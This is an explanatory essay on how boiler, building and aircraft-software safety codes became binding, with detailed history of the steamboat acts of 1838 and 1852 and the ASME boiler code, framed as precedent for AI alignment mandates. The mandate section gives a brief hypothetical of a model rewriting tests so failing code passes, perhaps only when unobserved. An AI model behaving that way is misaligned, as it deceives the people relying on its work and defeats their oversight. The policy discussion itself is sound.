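# How boiler, building and aviation codes turned known safety techniques into law

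## Three codes and three ways of being binding

A safety code is a written set of technical rules for making or running something that can kill people when it fails. Steam boilers, buildings and aircraft software each have one. In all three fields, engineers knew a good deal about preventing failures before any government required them to act on it. The codes made using that knowledge obligatory, or nearly so, through different legal routes. The difference matters now because legislators are considering whether to require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to use particular safety techniques, and the older codes are among the few precedents with a long record.

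### What each code guards against

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water to make steam. In an open pot water boils at 212 °F (100 °C), but under pressure it stays liquid at much higher temperatures. If the shell splits, the pressure drops at once, leaving the water far above its boiling point, and part of it flashes into steam. That steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the water it came from, according to *A Boiler* (Axtman, 1996), an article for boiler inspectors.

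The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates industrial accidents but has no power to regulate. Its *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) lists three conditions for an explosion of this kind: a liquid hotter than its normal boiling point, a container that keeps the pressure high enough to stop it boiling, and the sudden loss of that container. The pressure does not have to exceed the vessel's rating, so the explosion can happen even when the safety valve works perfectly. A valve guards against excess pressure but not against a shell that has worn thin, so boiler rules also have to cover metal, joints and inspection.

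The accident behind that account happened at a box factory in St. Louis on April 3, 2017. The vessel was a hot-water tank that fed the factory's steam generators. It was not itself a boiler, but the physics is the same. It held about 510 gallons at 330 °F. Corrosion had thinned the bottom until it tore open, and the tank, which weighed nearly a ton, went through the roof, rose about 425 feet and came down through the roof of a linen company a block away. Four people died. CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* put the energy released at about 350 pounds of TNT. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it counts all the heat in the water above the temperature of its surroundings, and much of that heat did no mechanical work.

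Buildings can fail in more ways than boilers, so building codes cover more. *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists structure, foundations, exits, stairs, wiring, plumbing, fire protection, energy use and, where the location calls for it, resistance to earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. Some rules are prescriptive and specify what to build, such as the maximum spacing of wall studs on the first floor of a two-story house. Performance rules specify the required result, such as the maximum compressive stress that the floor lumber may carry. Most building codes rely on prescriptive design, which is easier to enforce because anyone can check stud spacing with a tape measure, while checking a stress requires a calculation and some trust in whoever did it.

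Software on a modern airliner turns the pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces, meters fuel to the engines and calculates the speed and altitude on the displays. A mistake in it can bring down an aircraft that has no mechanical faults. Software does not corrode or crack, so a mechanic cannot find the mistake by inspecting the aircraft, and every copy of the program has the same mistake. Engineers give each program a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to E, where a failure would not affect safety. The higher the level, the more evidence they have to produce about how they developed the program.

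### Where the legal force comes from

A standard is a set of technical criteria on one topic, such as the size of a water pipe. A code is a larger body of rules, often built out of standards and worded so that officials can enforce it. People in the trade use the two words loosely. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), for example, calls its boiler code a standard. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under powers that a statute gives it.

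In many countries a ministry sets the building code. In the United States private bodies write most such codes, but only a government can make them binding on the public. It usually does this through incorporation by reference, in which a statute or regulation gives a private document legal force by naming it, normally with its edition. A complete set of rules that a private body writes for governments to adopt is called a model code.

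The boiler code and the building code become law, but DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not. None of the three is itself a statute, although people often speak of them as if they were.

Boiler codes come closest to the common belief. ASME's committees write the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, and states make it compulsory through their own laws. The *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024), from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, shows that 48 of the 50 states require the section on power boilers, which supply high-pressure steam. Wyoming requires only the sections on pressure vessels, and the row for Idaho is blank. An older ASME count gives 49 states, probably because it includes every state that has adopted any section.

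Some states tie their law to the code more closely than others. Officials reporting to the Wisconsin Legislature in 2011 found that all four neighboring states named particular editions and added their own amendments. South Carolina's boiler act, in a 2006 copy from the state's licensing department (LLR), required new boilers to meet generally accepted national engineering standards and treated compliance with the ASME code as enough to meet them.

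The code had legal force in St. Louis, but it did not protect the people there. The manufacturer had built the factory's tank to ASME rules and registered it in 1997, and the city was responsible for inspecting such vessels. CSB found that the city never inspected this one, partly because it lacked staff and partly because the company had neglected its own legal duties. When a contractor patched the corroded bottom in 2012, the inspector responsible for the repair watched only the final pressure test, which the tank passed. CSB judged that a ring of old steel beside the patch was probably already too thin.

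Adoption of building codes is more scattered. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single building code binds the whole country, except for factory-made homes, because states, cities and tribes choose which codes to adopt and may adopt them in whole or in part. The International Code Council (ICC), a private body established in 1994, brought together three organizations that had each written a model code for a different part of the country. Rossberg and Leon, in *Evolution of Codes in the USA*, describe the result as a single national code, which is true of the model text but not of the law.

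ICC's *Master I Code Adoption Chart* (2026) lists 43 states with a statewide edition of the International Building Code, which covers new buildings other than small houses. In the other seven, only some state or local bodies have adopted it. The statewide editions range from the 2012 edition, in Indiana and Texas, to the 2024 edition, in eight states. These counts are approximate, since ICC warns that not every jurisdiction reports to it.

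Amendments add to the variation, so neighboring cities can have different building codes. State of Oklahoma's *Adopted Building Codes* offers only the state's changes to the model codes for download, and builders have to find the underlying text elsewhere. City of Wood Dale's *Updates Effective April 1, 2026* (2026) records that the council of this city in Illinois, one of the seven states without a statewide edition, adopted ICC's 2021 codes with local amendments in February 2026. Other states were already using the 2024 edition by then.

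For aircraft software, the binding rules are instead the airworthiness regulations that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. DO-178C comes from RTCA, a private standards body. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, which is one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets those regulations.

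A company may propose a method other than DO-178C, and FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) explained how to do so for the previous edition of the standard. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows an alternative only if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. An aircraft supplier that doesn't follow DO-178C therefore breaks no law, but it has to persuade a regulator that its alternative is as good. A boiler maker in a state that has adopted the ASME code generally starts without that choice.

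### The main dates

- **1823:** France issues rules for high-pressure steam boilers.
- **1838:** The US Congress passes a steamboat act that requires boiler inspections.
- **1852:** A second steamboat act adds a hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill the boiler with water and pump it above its working pressure to show that it holds.
- **1905:** The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, publishes a building code, according to Fine Homebuilding's *A History of U.S. Building Codes*.
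- **1907–1908:** Massachusetts passes a boiler law and writes detailed rules under it. (ASME dates the act to 1909.)
- **1914:** ASME completes the first edition of its boiler code, a book of 114 small pages that it publishes in 1915.
- **1915, 1927 and 1940:** The three regional building-code bodies form, by the dates in Engineering Design Resources' *Building Codes*. Their model codes serve the Northeast, the Midwest and West, and the South.
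- **1982:** RTCA publishes DO-178.
- **2011:** RTCA publishes DO-178C, the current edition, in December.

In the United States, boiler laws came before the private code. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the next year there was another at a shoe factory in Lynn. According to ASME, the two explosions led the governor to demand action. Ohio drafted its own boiler law in 1911. States were already legislating when ASME began work on a code for the whole industry, so governments were ready to adopt it.

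### What an alignment mandate would require

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair a program that fails its tests. An aligned model would repair the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, and might do so only when it predicts that nobody will look.

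An alignment mandate is a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to use a specified alignment technique or meet a specified alignment test. For example, a legislature might forbid a company to release a model until the company has given it 1,000 repair jobs of this kind, each with an unguarded chance to tamper with the tests, and shown that the model tampered in fewer than ten. That would be a performance rule, whereas a law requiring developers to use a named training method would be prescriptive.

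Either sort could take any of the older codes' legal forms. States could write a private standard into their own law, as most have with boilers, or adopt it piecemeal with amendments, as they and their cities do with buildings. A federal agency could instead impose a general duty and accept the standard as one way of meeting it. That last form leaves room for better techniques but requires a regulator able to judge them.

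The legal form of the boiler, building and aviation codes is the easier part to copy. The codes also depended, to different degrees, on conditions that a legislature cannot create by passing a law, and whether each of these conditions holds for AI is an open question.

One question is whether people can see AI failures, count them and trace them to a cause. After the St. Louis explosion, by comparison, investigators had a torn piece of steel and could measure how thin it had become.

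Another is whether a consensus body exists, meaning a committee of makers, users, insurers, officials and others that writes a standard under set rules for balance and voting. NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, describes building-standards committees as balanced so that no one group dominates. Could AI developers and the people their models affect agree on the text of a rule under similar terms, and who would convene them?

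The remaining condition is that outsiders can inspect the work. A building inspector can measure the gap between two studs, but a boiler inspector with a pressure gauge can still miss thin metal. Could an outsider check, by examination or test, that an AI developer had followed the required practice and that it had worked?

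## The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852: an inspection law without a test, then with one

In 1838 and 1852, Congress passed laws to prevent steamboat boiler explosions. The first required inspections but gave inspectors nothing definite to check, and the second added a pressure test. Because the hazard and the industry were much the same both times, comparing the laws comes close to an experiment on the test's effect, but Congress also changed several other things in 1852.

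### Finding out why boilers burst

In February 1830 a boiler on the Helen McGregor burst at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Nobody at the time could say with authority why boilers burst. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) lists the theories that were circulating. Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which ignited. Others blamed electricity. A popular theory held that when the water ran low and the iron glowed red, fresh water hitting the metal turned to steam so fast that it burst the boiler.

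The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. His agents learned little from the boat owners, who told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying the problem. He agreed to fund a list of experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who would supervise them, estimated that they would cost about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before paid for private research.

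The experiments ran from 1831 to 1836. Bache's team built a small glass boiler, to watch the water, and an iron one a foot across and three feet long. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. (Water does flash into steam once a shell has split, as in St. Louis in 2017, but this makes the rupture violent and does not start it.) The team also showed that water did not break down into explosive gas inside a boiler. They took boilers to an abandoned quarry and burst one by raising the pressure slowly, although men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

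Once the exotic theories were ruled out, the explanation was fairly simple. A boiler bursts when the steam pressure exceeds what the metal can withstand, and low water is dangerous because metal with no water against it overheats and weakens. Someone who understood this would check the plate, the gauges and the water supply.

Few of the men running the boats learned of the Institute's findings. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic study of explosions on the western rivers, report that only 500 copies were printed, apart from installments in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report on explosions, with long abstracts of the Institute's work. But after the Knoxville blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, the captain of a nearby boat wrote that someone had offered her engineer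 a pamphlet on explosions that same day. The engineer had replied that he knew his business and did not need such books.

### The act of 1838

In its general report, the Institute recommended government inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress showed little interest at first. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838, but the House resisted it until April 25, when all four boilers of the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

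Under the 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, a federal district judge appointed inspectors when a boat's owner or master applied. They examined the boilers every six months and signed a certificate giving their opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use." The owner or master paid each inspector five dollars. Congress set no pressure limit, minimum plate thickness or test, and it did not specify what should happen if the inspectors' opinion was unfavorable.

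Congress left pressure testing out of the 1838 act, although a Philadelphia committee had recommended it for boilers more than ten years earlier. Gunmakers tested barrels in much the same way. Invention & Technology dates the committee's recommendation to 1817, and Bernhardt dates it to 1824.

The fees were the inspectors' only income from the work, and Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. They argue that even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing useful by looking at a boiler without testing it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note that likens the act's missing details to those of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, adds that the judges knew little about boilers, and that the people who did know tended to have a stake in building them, which disqualified them.

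The rest of the act relied mostly on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years at hard labor, and in a civil suit a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

One section of the act did address a real cause of explosions. The great majority happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The act required crews to open the safety valve at every stop or face a $200 fine, but inspectors came twice a year and could not know whether crews complied.

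### The act of 1852

Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The act, which Congress passed on August 30, 1852, required inspectors to carry out a hydrostatic test on a passenger boat's boilers before they went into service and every year afterward. For high-pressure boilers, the usual kind on the western rivers, the test pressure was one and a half times the boat's permitted working pressure.

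The 1852 act's benchmark was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. It could work at 110 pounds per square inch (psi) and had to hold 165 psi when tested. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with that one. Langlois and colleagues treat 110 psi as a ceiling for every boiler, which is the natural reading because the act also capped the test at 165 psi. Low-pressure boilers could work at three-quarters of their test pressure, which left a smaller margin.

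Testing a boiler with cold water under pressure is safer than testing it with steam because the water stores little energy. A weak boiler leaks or tears instead of exploding, and everyone present can see whether it held. Under the 1838 act, an inspector could barely look at a boiler and still sign a certificate giving his opinion of it. The 1852 act required him to record the pressure he had applied and swear to the certificate, and he could be imprisoned for six months if it was false.

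Much of the 1852 act concerned things a pressure test cannot show. Makers had to stamp every boiler plate with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron. The water supply had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues (the tubes that carry hot gas through the boiler), even when the boat was stopped. Bernhardt puts the usual depth over the flues at about one inch. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach if they thought it necessary. Engineers and pilots needed a one-year license, which they could lose for negligence.

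Congress also stopped owners from paying inspectors directly. Owners instead paid the Treasury between $20 and $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, and the Treasury paid the inspectors a fixed salary. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. A local board that refused a certificate had to give its reasons in writing, and no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had corrected the faults. The owner could appeal to one of nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed.

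Not everything in the act worked. It required fusible alloys, metals that melt at a set temperature and let the steam out before the boiler bursts. The Franklin Institute had found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of such an alloy and spoil it, and Bache had proposed sealing the alloy in a tube. An inventor, Cadwallader Evans, developed such a device, and the Treasury had it on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt, whose history centers on this device, says it apparently did not work well. The engineers called it a humbug and complained that it took away their control of the machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The same laboratory that had cleared up the causes of explosions had backed it, so good science behind a requirement did not guarantee that the required device would work on a river.

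Crews ignored the pressure limit too. According to letters Bernhardt cites from 1853, the first year under the new law, boats on the rivers usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170. Those boats were running above the highest pressure the law allowed even in a test. Engineers ran at high pressure because a boat that lacked power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat.

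### What happened to the explosions

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effects of the two acts. They took explosions and deaths from a list Denault had compiled from newspapers, government reports and directories of lost vessels, and divided the counts by estimates of traffic in person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Traffic on the western rivers grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the number of explosions alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a trip was.

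They then fitted an equation to the 36 yearly rates:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × log(average age of the fleet) + d × log(people per boat) + k × law

The last variable, "law," is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853, when the act's inspection rules took effect on the western rivers. Its coefficient, *k*, measures the change in the rate after the law took effect, controlling for the long trend and for changes in age and crowding. For explosions, *k* was -1.049. Because the equation is in logarithms, the explosion rate was e^(-1.049), or about 0.35, times what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 65 percent. For deaths, *k* was -1.755, a reduction of about 83 percent. Both results are significant at the 1 percent level. A second model, designed for counts of rare events, also showed significant reductions in both.

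They also tested other starting dates to see whether any year would give the same result. Breaks at 1848 and 1850 showed no significant effect, while breaks at 1854 and 1856 showed significant but weaker effects, as one would expect if the real change came at the start of 1853.

Finally, they projected the pre-law pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the act. Multiplying their published rates by their traffic figures turns the result back into explosions:

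| Year | Actual explosions | Projected without the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 5 | 22 |
| 1854 | 10 | 19 |
| 1855 | 7 | 18 |
| 1856 | 3 | 17 |
| 1857 | 4 | 16 |
| 1858 | 5 | 15 |
| 1859 | 7 | 13 |
| 1860 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 47 | about 131 |

The gap between the projected and actual number of explosions narrows from 17 in the first year to about 4 in the last, because the projection keeps falling while the actual number stops falling after the first drop.

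A similar variable for the 1838 act was never statistically significant, and Langlois and colleagues did not print the model that included it. The raw numbers are less clear-cut. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839, and the rate per person-mile fell by more than half and stayed well below its 1838 level. Some of that drop was part of the long-term trend. The criminal penalties may also have frightened a few owners, or the Institute's findings may have begun to reach boatbuilders. A nonsignificant coefficient reported without a margin of error does not show that the act had no effect. The case against the act rests at least as much on historians' accounts of its inspectors.

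### How far to trust the numbers

The study is a first draft, and in places it shows. In the traffic table, for example, the mileage for 1830 is a copy of the mileage for 1828. A more important slip affects the Chow test, which asks whether one set of coefficients can describe the years both before and after the law. The draft prints a result of 5.31, against a critical value of 2.71. Its own sums of squared errors are 7.936 for the whole period, 4.61 for the years before and 0.50 for the years after, and they give a smaller figure:

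F = [(7.936 - 5.11) ÷ 4] ÷ [5.11 ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

The printed calculation subtracts 0.50 where it should add it. The corrected result still exceeds the critical value, so the conclusion holds. But the "after" group has only nine years of data for estimating four coefficients, and one of those years is 1852, before the new inspections began.

The figures for deaths are less reliable than those for explosions. Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions*, apparently from 1858, describes a single explosion and fire that reportedly killed at least 250 people, but Denault's series shows no more than about 137 deaths in any year after 1852. The magazine may have printed an early exaggeration, or Denault may have left out people who died in the fire. Both sources indicate that safety worsened again. The magazine credited the inspectors with three quiet years, then complained that western boats were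 once more earning the name "floating coffins." In Denault's series, deaths rose from 108 in 1855–1857 to 346 in 1858–1860.

It is harder to tell which part of the act deserves the credit. Langlois and colleagues favor the hydrostatic test, but their equation shows only that something changed in 1853, and Congress introduced the test, the stamped plate, the licenses and the salaried inspectors together. Boatbuilders were also improving their machinery. Around 1850 many fitted "doctor" pumps, which kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat stood at a dock, and they began to use glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends of wrought iron. These changes spread over several years, so they explain a sudden drop in 1853 less well than the law does. The pressure ceiling probably did little, since crews widely ignored it. The test is a plausible main cause because it would have taken the weakest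 boilers out of service, but the salaries and licenses could have mattered as much. The act exempted ferries and tugs, so comparing them with the regulated boats might have helped settle the question.

### Was the old system failing?

The historian John G. Burke gave the best-known account of the two acts in 1966. He argued that owners left to themselves could not keep passengers safe, and that public anger and pressure from scientists and engineers pushed a reluctant Congress into regulation that did. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise credits the acts with transforming the industry. A contemporary correspondent of Scientific American gave a similar picture, recalling that disasters were "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 law.

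Langlois and colleagues reply that a journey was getting safer all along. Explosions on the western rivers rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850, but traffic grew 32-fold, so newspaper readers saw more disasters every decade even as the risk of any given trip fell. Langlois and colleagues add that boiler explosions killed people at roughly the same rate per mile as American cars did for most of the twentieth century.

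Their own figures suggest, though, that progress had slowed. Per billion person-miles, there were about 21 explosions in 1831–1838, 10 in 1839–1845, 8 in 1846–1852 and 2 in 1853–1860. Owners and builders had more than halved the rate without an effective law, but it was falling slowly in the years just before 1852, and then it fell by nearly three-quarters. Burke was wrong if he meant that boilers were becoming more dangerous, but he was right that the second act improved safety much faster than the industry was doing on its own.

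Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules. The Institute's findings came before the rules, and the inspectors of 1852 could hardly have known what to look for without them. But the equation has no variable for research, and there was no significant break in 1850, just after the 10,000 copies came out. If the knowledge spread slowly, its effect would be part of the trend and could not be separated from the effects of better pumps and more careful owners.

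### The Sultana and the act of 1871

On April 27, 1865, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, far beyond its capacity, and most of them were Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 people died, and it remains the deadliest maritime disaster in US history.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* traces the explosion to a bad repair. A boilermaker at first refused to patch one of the boilers without more extensive work, then gave in to pressure from the crew. The 1852 act was in force and covered the situation well enough. Inspectors could order repairs between the yearly tests, and a licensed engineer who failed to report a defect could lose his license. But corruption was widespread in the soldiers' transport, and officials let the boat sail although people knew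 about both the boiler and the crowding. A yearly test doesn't protect against a patch made since the last one unless someone with authority holds the boat.

The weakness lay partly in how Congress had organized the inspectors. Local officials chose them, and the nine supervising inspectors, each responsible for a huge territory, had to meet only once a year. In 1871 Congress put the system under a central Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to make safety rules, investigate accidents and limit the number of passengers. Congress kept the regular boiler inspections and updated the technical requirements, but most of the changes concerned the inspectors. Denault's series stops in 1860, so it cannot show whether explosions fell again after 1871.

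## The ASME boiler code: a formula, a stamp and a ban on joints nobody could inspect

On the morning of March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. An inspector had examined the inside of the boiler twelve weeks earlier and found nothing wrong. He had probably not been careless, since the steel had cracked where two plates overlapped and he could not see between them. Ten years later, ASME's boiler code dealt with such cracks mainly by changing how makers joined the plates.

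### The Brockton boiler

The fullest early account is The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company printed in its magazine that April. (Some ASME pages date the explosion to March 10, but Brockton held its centennial memorial on March 20.)

E. Kendall & Sons had built the boiler in 1891. It was a horizontal steel cylinder six feet across and 17 feet long, with 140 tubes inside. The shell had four rings, each made from a plate three-eighths of an inch thick that the maker rolled into a hoop. The ends of each plate overlapped and were held together by two rows of rivets, a joint called a lap seam. The boiler passed a pressure test at 150 psi in the maker's shop, and inspectors kept checking it for as long as it was in use.

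By 1905 the factory had a newer boiler and kept the old one in reserve. Workers fired it up on Sunday, March 19, and it failed a few minutes before eight the next morning. The rear ring tore open along its lap seam, and most of the rest of the boiler flew 211 feet. About 200 people were in the part of the factory that collapsed. Many of the dead had survived the collapse but could not get out before the fire reached them.

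The evidence did not fit the usual explanations, excess pressure and low water. According to the New England Historical Society, the boiler was running at 80 psi, below its rating of 90. Massachusetts required every boiler to have a fusible plug, which melts if the water drops far enough to uncover it, and investigators found this boiler's plug intact. A centennial article from the National Board says the boiler overheated, which is hard to reconcile with the intact plug.

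The Hartford company had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, since its own inspector had passed the boiler on December 28. But all five boiler experts at the inquest, including two who worked for the state, testified that lap seams were prone to hidden cracks that no known test would find. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with "the man who devised this particular type of boiler."

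### What engineers already knew

Engineers had known about these cracks for years. In December 1897 the trade weekly American Machinist reported a boiler explosion at an elevator works in Rochester, New York. The boiler was only four years old and was carrying its usual 90 psi. The explosion killed two men, including Patrick Shields, an inspector for the same Hartford company, who had come to check the gauges and valves. The company's president, J. M. Allen, wrote that no inspection short of cutting the boiler to pieces could have found the crack.

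The company had also worked out how the cracks started. Boilermakers curled a flat plate into a hoop by passing it between rollers, but the rollers lost their grip on the last five or six inches, which stayed nearly straight. To close the hoop, one man held a sledgehammer against the projecting edge while another struck the shell from inside. The blows bent the cold steel sharply along the line where the plates touched, or along the rivet holes, where there was less metal to resist.

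A lapped hoop is not a true circle, as Farm Collector's *Lap Seam Versus Butt and Double Strap Seam* explains, so in ordinary use steam pressure pushes it toward a circle and flexes the seam. This flexing helped cause cracks that began on the surfaces where the two plates touched and worked outward, so nothing showed or leaked until a crack broke through. The Hartford company cut a piece of plate from one boiler that seemed to be in good condition and found that "the merest skin of metal" was holding it together in places.

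The company printed an article about this danger twice, sent warnings to boilermakers across the country and protested when its staff saw the hammering in boiler works. It recommended bending both ends of the plate gradually to the right curve before rolling the rest, which required no new technology. Heating the plate before hammering would also have helped, but most makers refused because hot plates buckled. An insurer could advise makers or refuse coverage, but it could not stop anyone from building or selling a boiler. The company itself continued to accept lap seams, and was still passing the Brockton boiler seven years after Rochester.

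Some steam enthusiasts doubt that the lap was the real problem. In a 2010 comment under a reprint of the Brockton account on a railway preservation forum, Jim Templin blamed makers who punched their rivet holes, which hardens the steel around each hole and makes it more likely to crack. He pointed out that British makers built large lap-seam boilers for pressures of up to 200 psi. Templin is an amateur, but his argument is plausible, and Allen had also mentioned punched holes as a source of strain. If Templin is right, banning lap seams was an indirect way of getting rid of badly made boilers. He suggests that inspectors would have wanted the ban anyway, because they can see what kind of joint a boiler has but not how its rivet holes were made twenty years earlier.

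### What the rules did about lap seams

Massachusetts responded to Brockton by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the rules limited boiler pressures, to 25 psi for cast iron, and covered plugs and rivets.

ASME's own code of 1914 was far more detailed. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), a draft set of state rules, reprinted all of it with a few changes for boilers already in use. The code required a different joint, the butt and double-strap joint, along the length of any new power boiler more than 36 inches across. The ends of the plate meet edge to edge, and the maker rivets steel strips over the join, one outside and one inside. The shell can then be a true circle, so pressure does not keep flexing the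 seam. The rivets are also harder to break because each one has to shear in two places instead of one, and the code counted a steel rivet in this position as twice as strong.

The code still allowed lap seams on small or low-pressure boilers. A power boiler could have one if it was no more than 36 inches across and ran at no more than 100 psi. A steam-heating boiler could be up to 60 inches across, but only at 15 psi or less. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across, so the code would not have allowed it a lap seam. ASME's committee also ruled out hammering the straps and the ends of the plates into shape, requiring makers to curve them "by pressure, not blows."

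The "ban on joints nobody could inspect" replaced the lap joint, which was hard to inspect and likely to crack, with a strapped joint. Cracks were less likely to start in the strapped joint, but it was no easier to inspect. Its straps cover the edges of the plate on both sides, so they hide at least as much metal as a lap does. *Lap seam crack*, a rule still in force in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, treats the typical crack as possible in either kind of joint and permanently bars any boiler with such a crack from holding steam.

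The alternative to a ban was stricter inspection. Rules for locomotive boilers, in a version that Farm Collector reprints, call for an "especially minute examination" of all laps and seams. Such an examination might find a crack that had reached the surface, but the crack at Brockton probably had not.

The 1914 code also controlled the steel. The mill had to take three samples from every plate. It pulled the first apart, and ordinary boiler plate had to break at between 55,000 and 65,000 pounds per square inch. It bent the second double while cold, and the third after heating it red and quenching it in water, and neither was allowed to crack. An upper limit on strength made sense because very strong steel tended to be brittle. The Hartford company had used the same limit in its own specifications in the 1890s.

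Many of the code's rules existed only so that somebody could check the boiler. The mill had to stamp each shell plate in three places with its own name, the batch of steel and the minimum strength, and the boilermaker had to leave at least one of those stamps visible on the finished boiler. The boiler's own stamp had to stay clear of insulation. Every boiler needed a spare connection where an inspector could attach a test gauge to check the accuracy of the regular one. Certain boilers had to stand at least 12 inches off the floor so that someone could look underneath.

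### The pressure formula

The code centers on a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler may run, derived from a balance of forces. Steam at pressure P pushes the two lengthwise halves of a cylindrical shell apart. The force is the pressure times the area of the opening between the halves, or P × 2R × L, where R is the shell's inside radius and L is its length.

Two strips of metal, one along each cut, hold the halves together. Each strip has an area of t × L, where t is the thickness of the plate. If the stress in the metal is S, the strips pull back with a force of 2 × S × t × L. Setting the two forces equal and canceling gives:

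S = (P × R) ÷ t

Engineers call this the hoop stress because it runs around the shell like the tension in a barrel hoop. A solid shell bursts when the hoop stress reaches TS, the steel's tensile strength, or the pull per square inch that breaks it. A riveted seam fails at a lower pressure because the rivet holes remove metal. The code therefore multiplies TS by E, the joint efficiency, which is the joint's strength divided by that of the same length of solid plate. The bursting pressure is then (TS × t × E) ÷ R.

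No boiler should run anywhere near its bursting pressure, so the last step is to divide by a factor of safety, FS. This is the calculated breaking load divided by the load the rule allows. The result is the code's formula:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

For new boilers the 1914 code set FS at 5.

An inspector can measure or look up everything in the formula. The mill stamped the plate's strength on the plate itself. For the joint's efficiency, E, the designer has to calculate a value for each way the joint could fail, such as the plate tearing between the rivet holes or the rivets shearing, and use the lowest. If the holes are 0.9 inches wide and their centers are 3 inches apart, they remove 30 percent of the plate along that line, so E cannot be more than 0.70.

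A similar calculation for the ends of the boiler gives a stress of (P × R) ÷ 2t, half as much. The seams running along a boiler are therefore more dangerous than the seams running around it, which the code generally allowed to be half as strong.

A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate, 55,000 psi steel and a joint efficiency of 0.70 has a calculated bursting pressure of (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.70) ÷ 30, or about 642 psi. Dividing that by a factor of safety gives the highest pressure at which its owner may run it. Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012) still uses this formula for power boilers installed before July 1983, with a minimum factor of 4. For horizontal tubular boilers with continuous lap seams more than 12 feet long, the factor is 8.

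| Factor of safety | Where it applies | Allowed pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Iowa, minimum for older power boilers | 160 psi |
| 5 | 1914 code, new boilers | 128 psi |
| 6 | California's 1916 draft, newly installed boilers without ASME's stamp | 107 psi |
| 8 | Iowa, older horizontal tubular boilers with long lap seams | 80 psi |

An Iowa owner whose boiler has a long lap seam may therefore run it at only half the pressure otherwise allowed for the same steel. The state does not explain the higher factor, but the reason is probably that nobody can be sure of the condition of the inside of the seam. Similarly, Iowa limits a boiler with welded seams to 15 psi, whatever the formula gives, unless the maker X-rayed the seams and heat-treated them to relieve stress.

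California's draft also set stricter requirements for boilers whose safety was uncertain. An unstamped boiler needed the higher factor of safety and had to be inspected jointly by the state and a second certified inspector. For lap-seam boilers already in use, the required factor rose with age. It reached 5 after 15 or 20 years, depending on whether the fire touched the shell, and generally rose by another 0.5 every five years after that. If the owner could not establish the age of such a boiler, the factor had to be at least 5.5.

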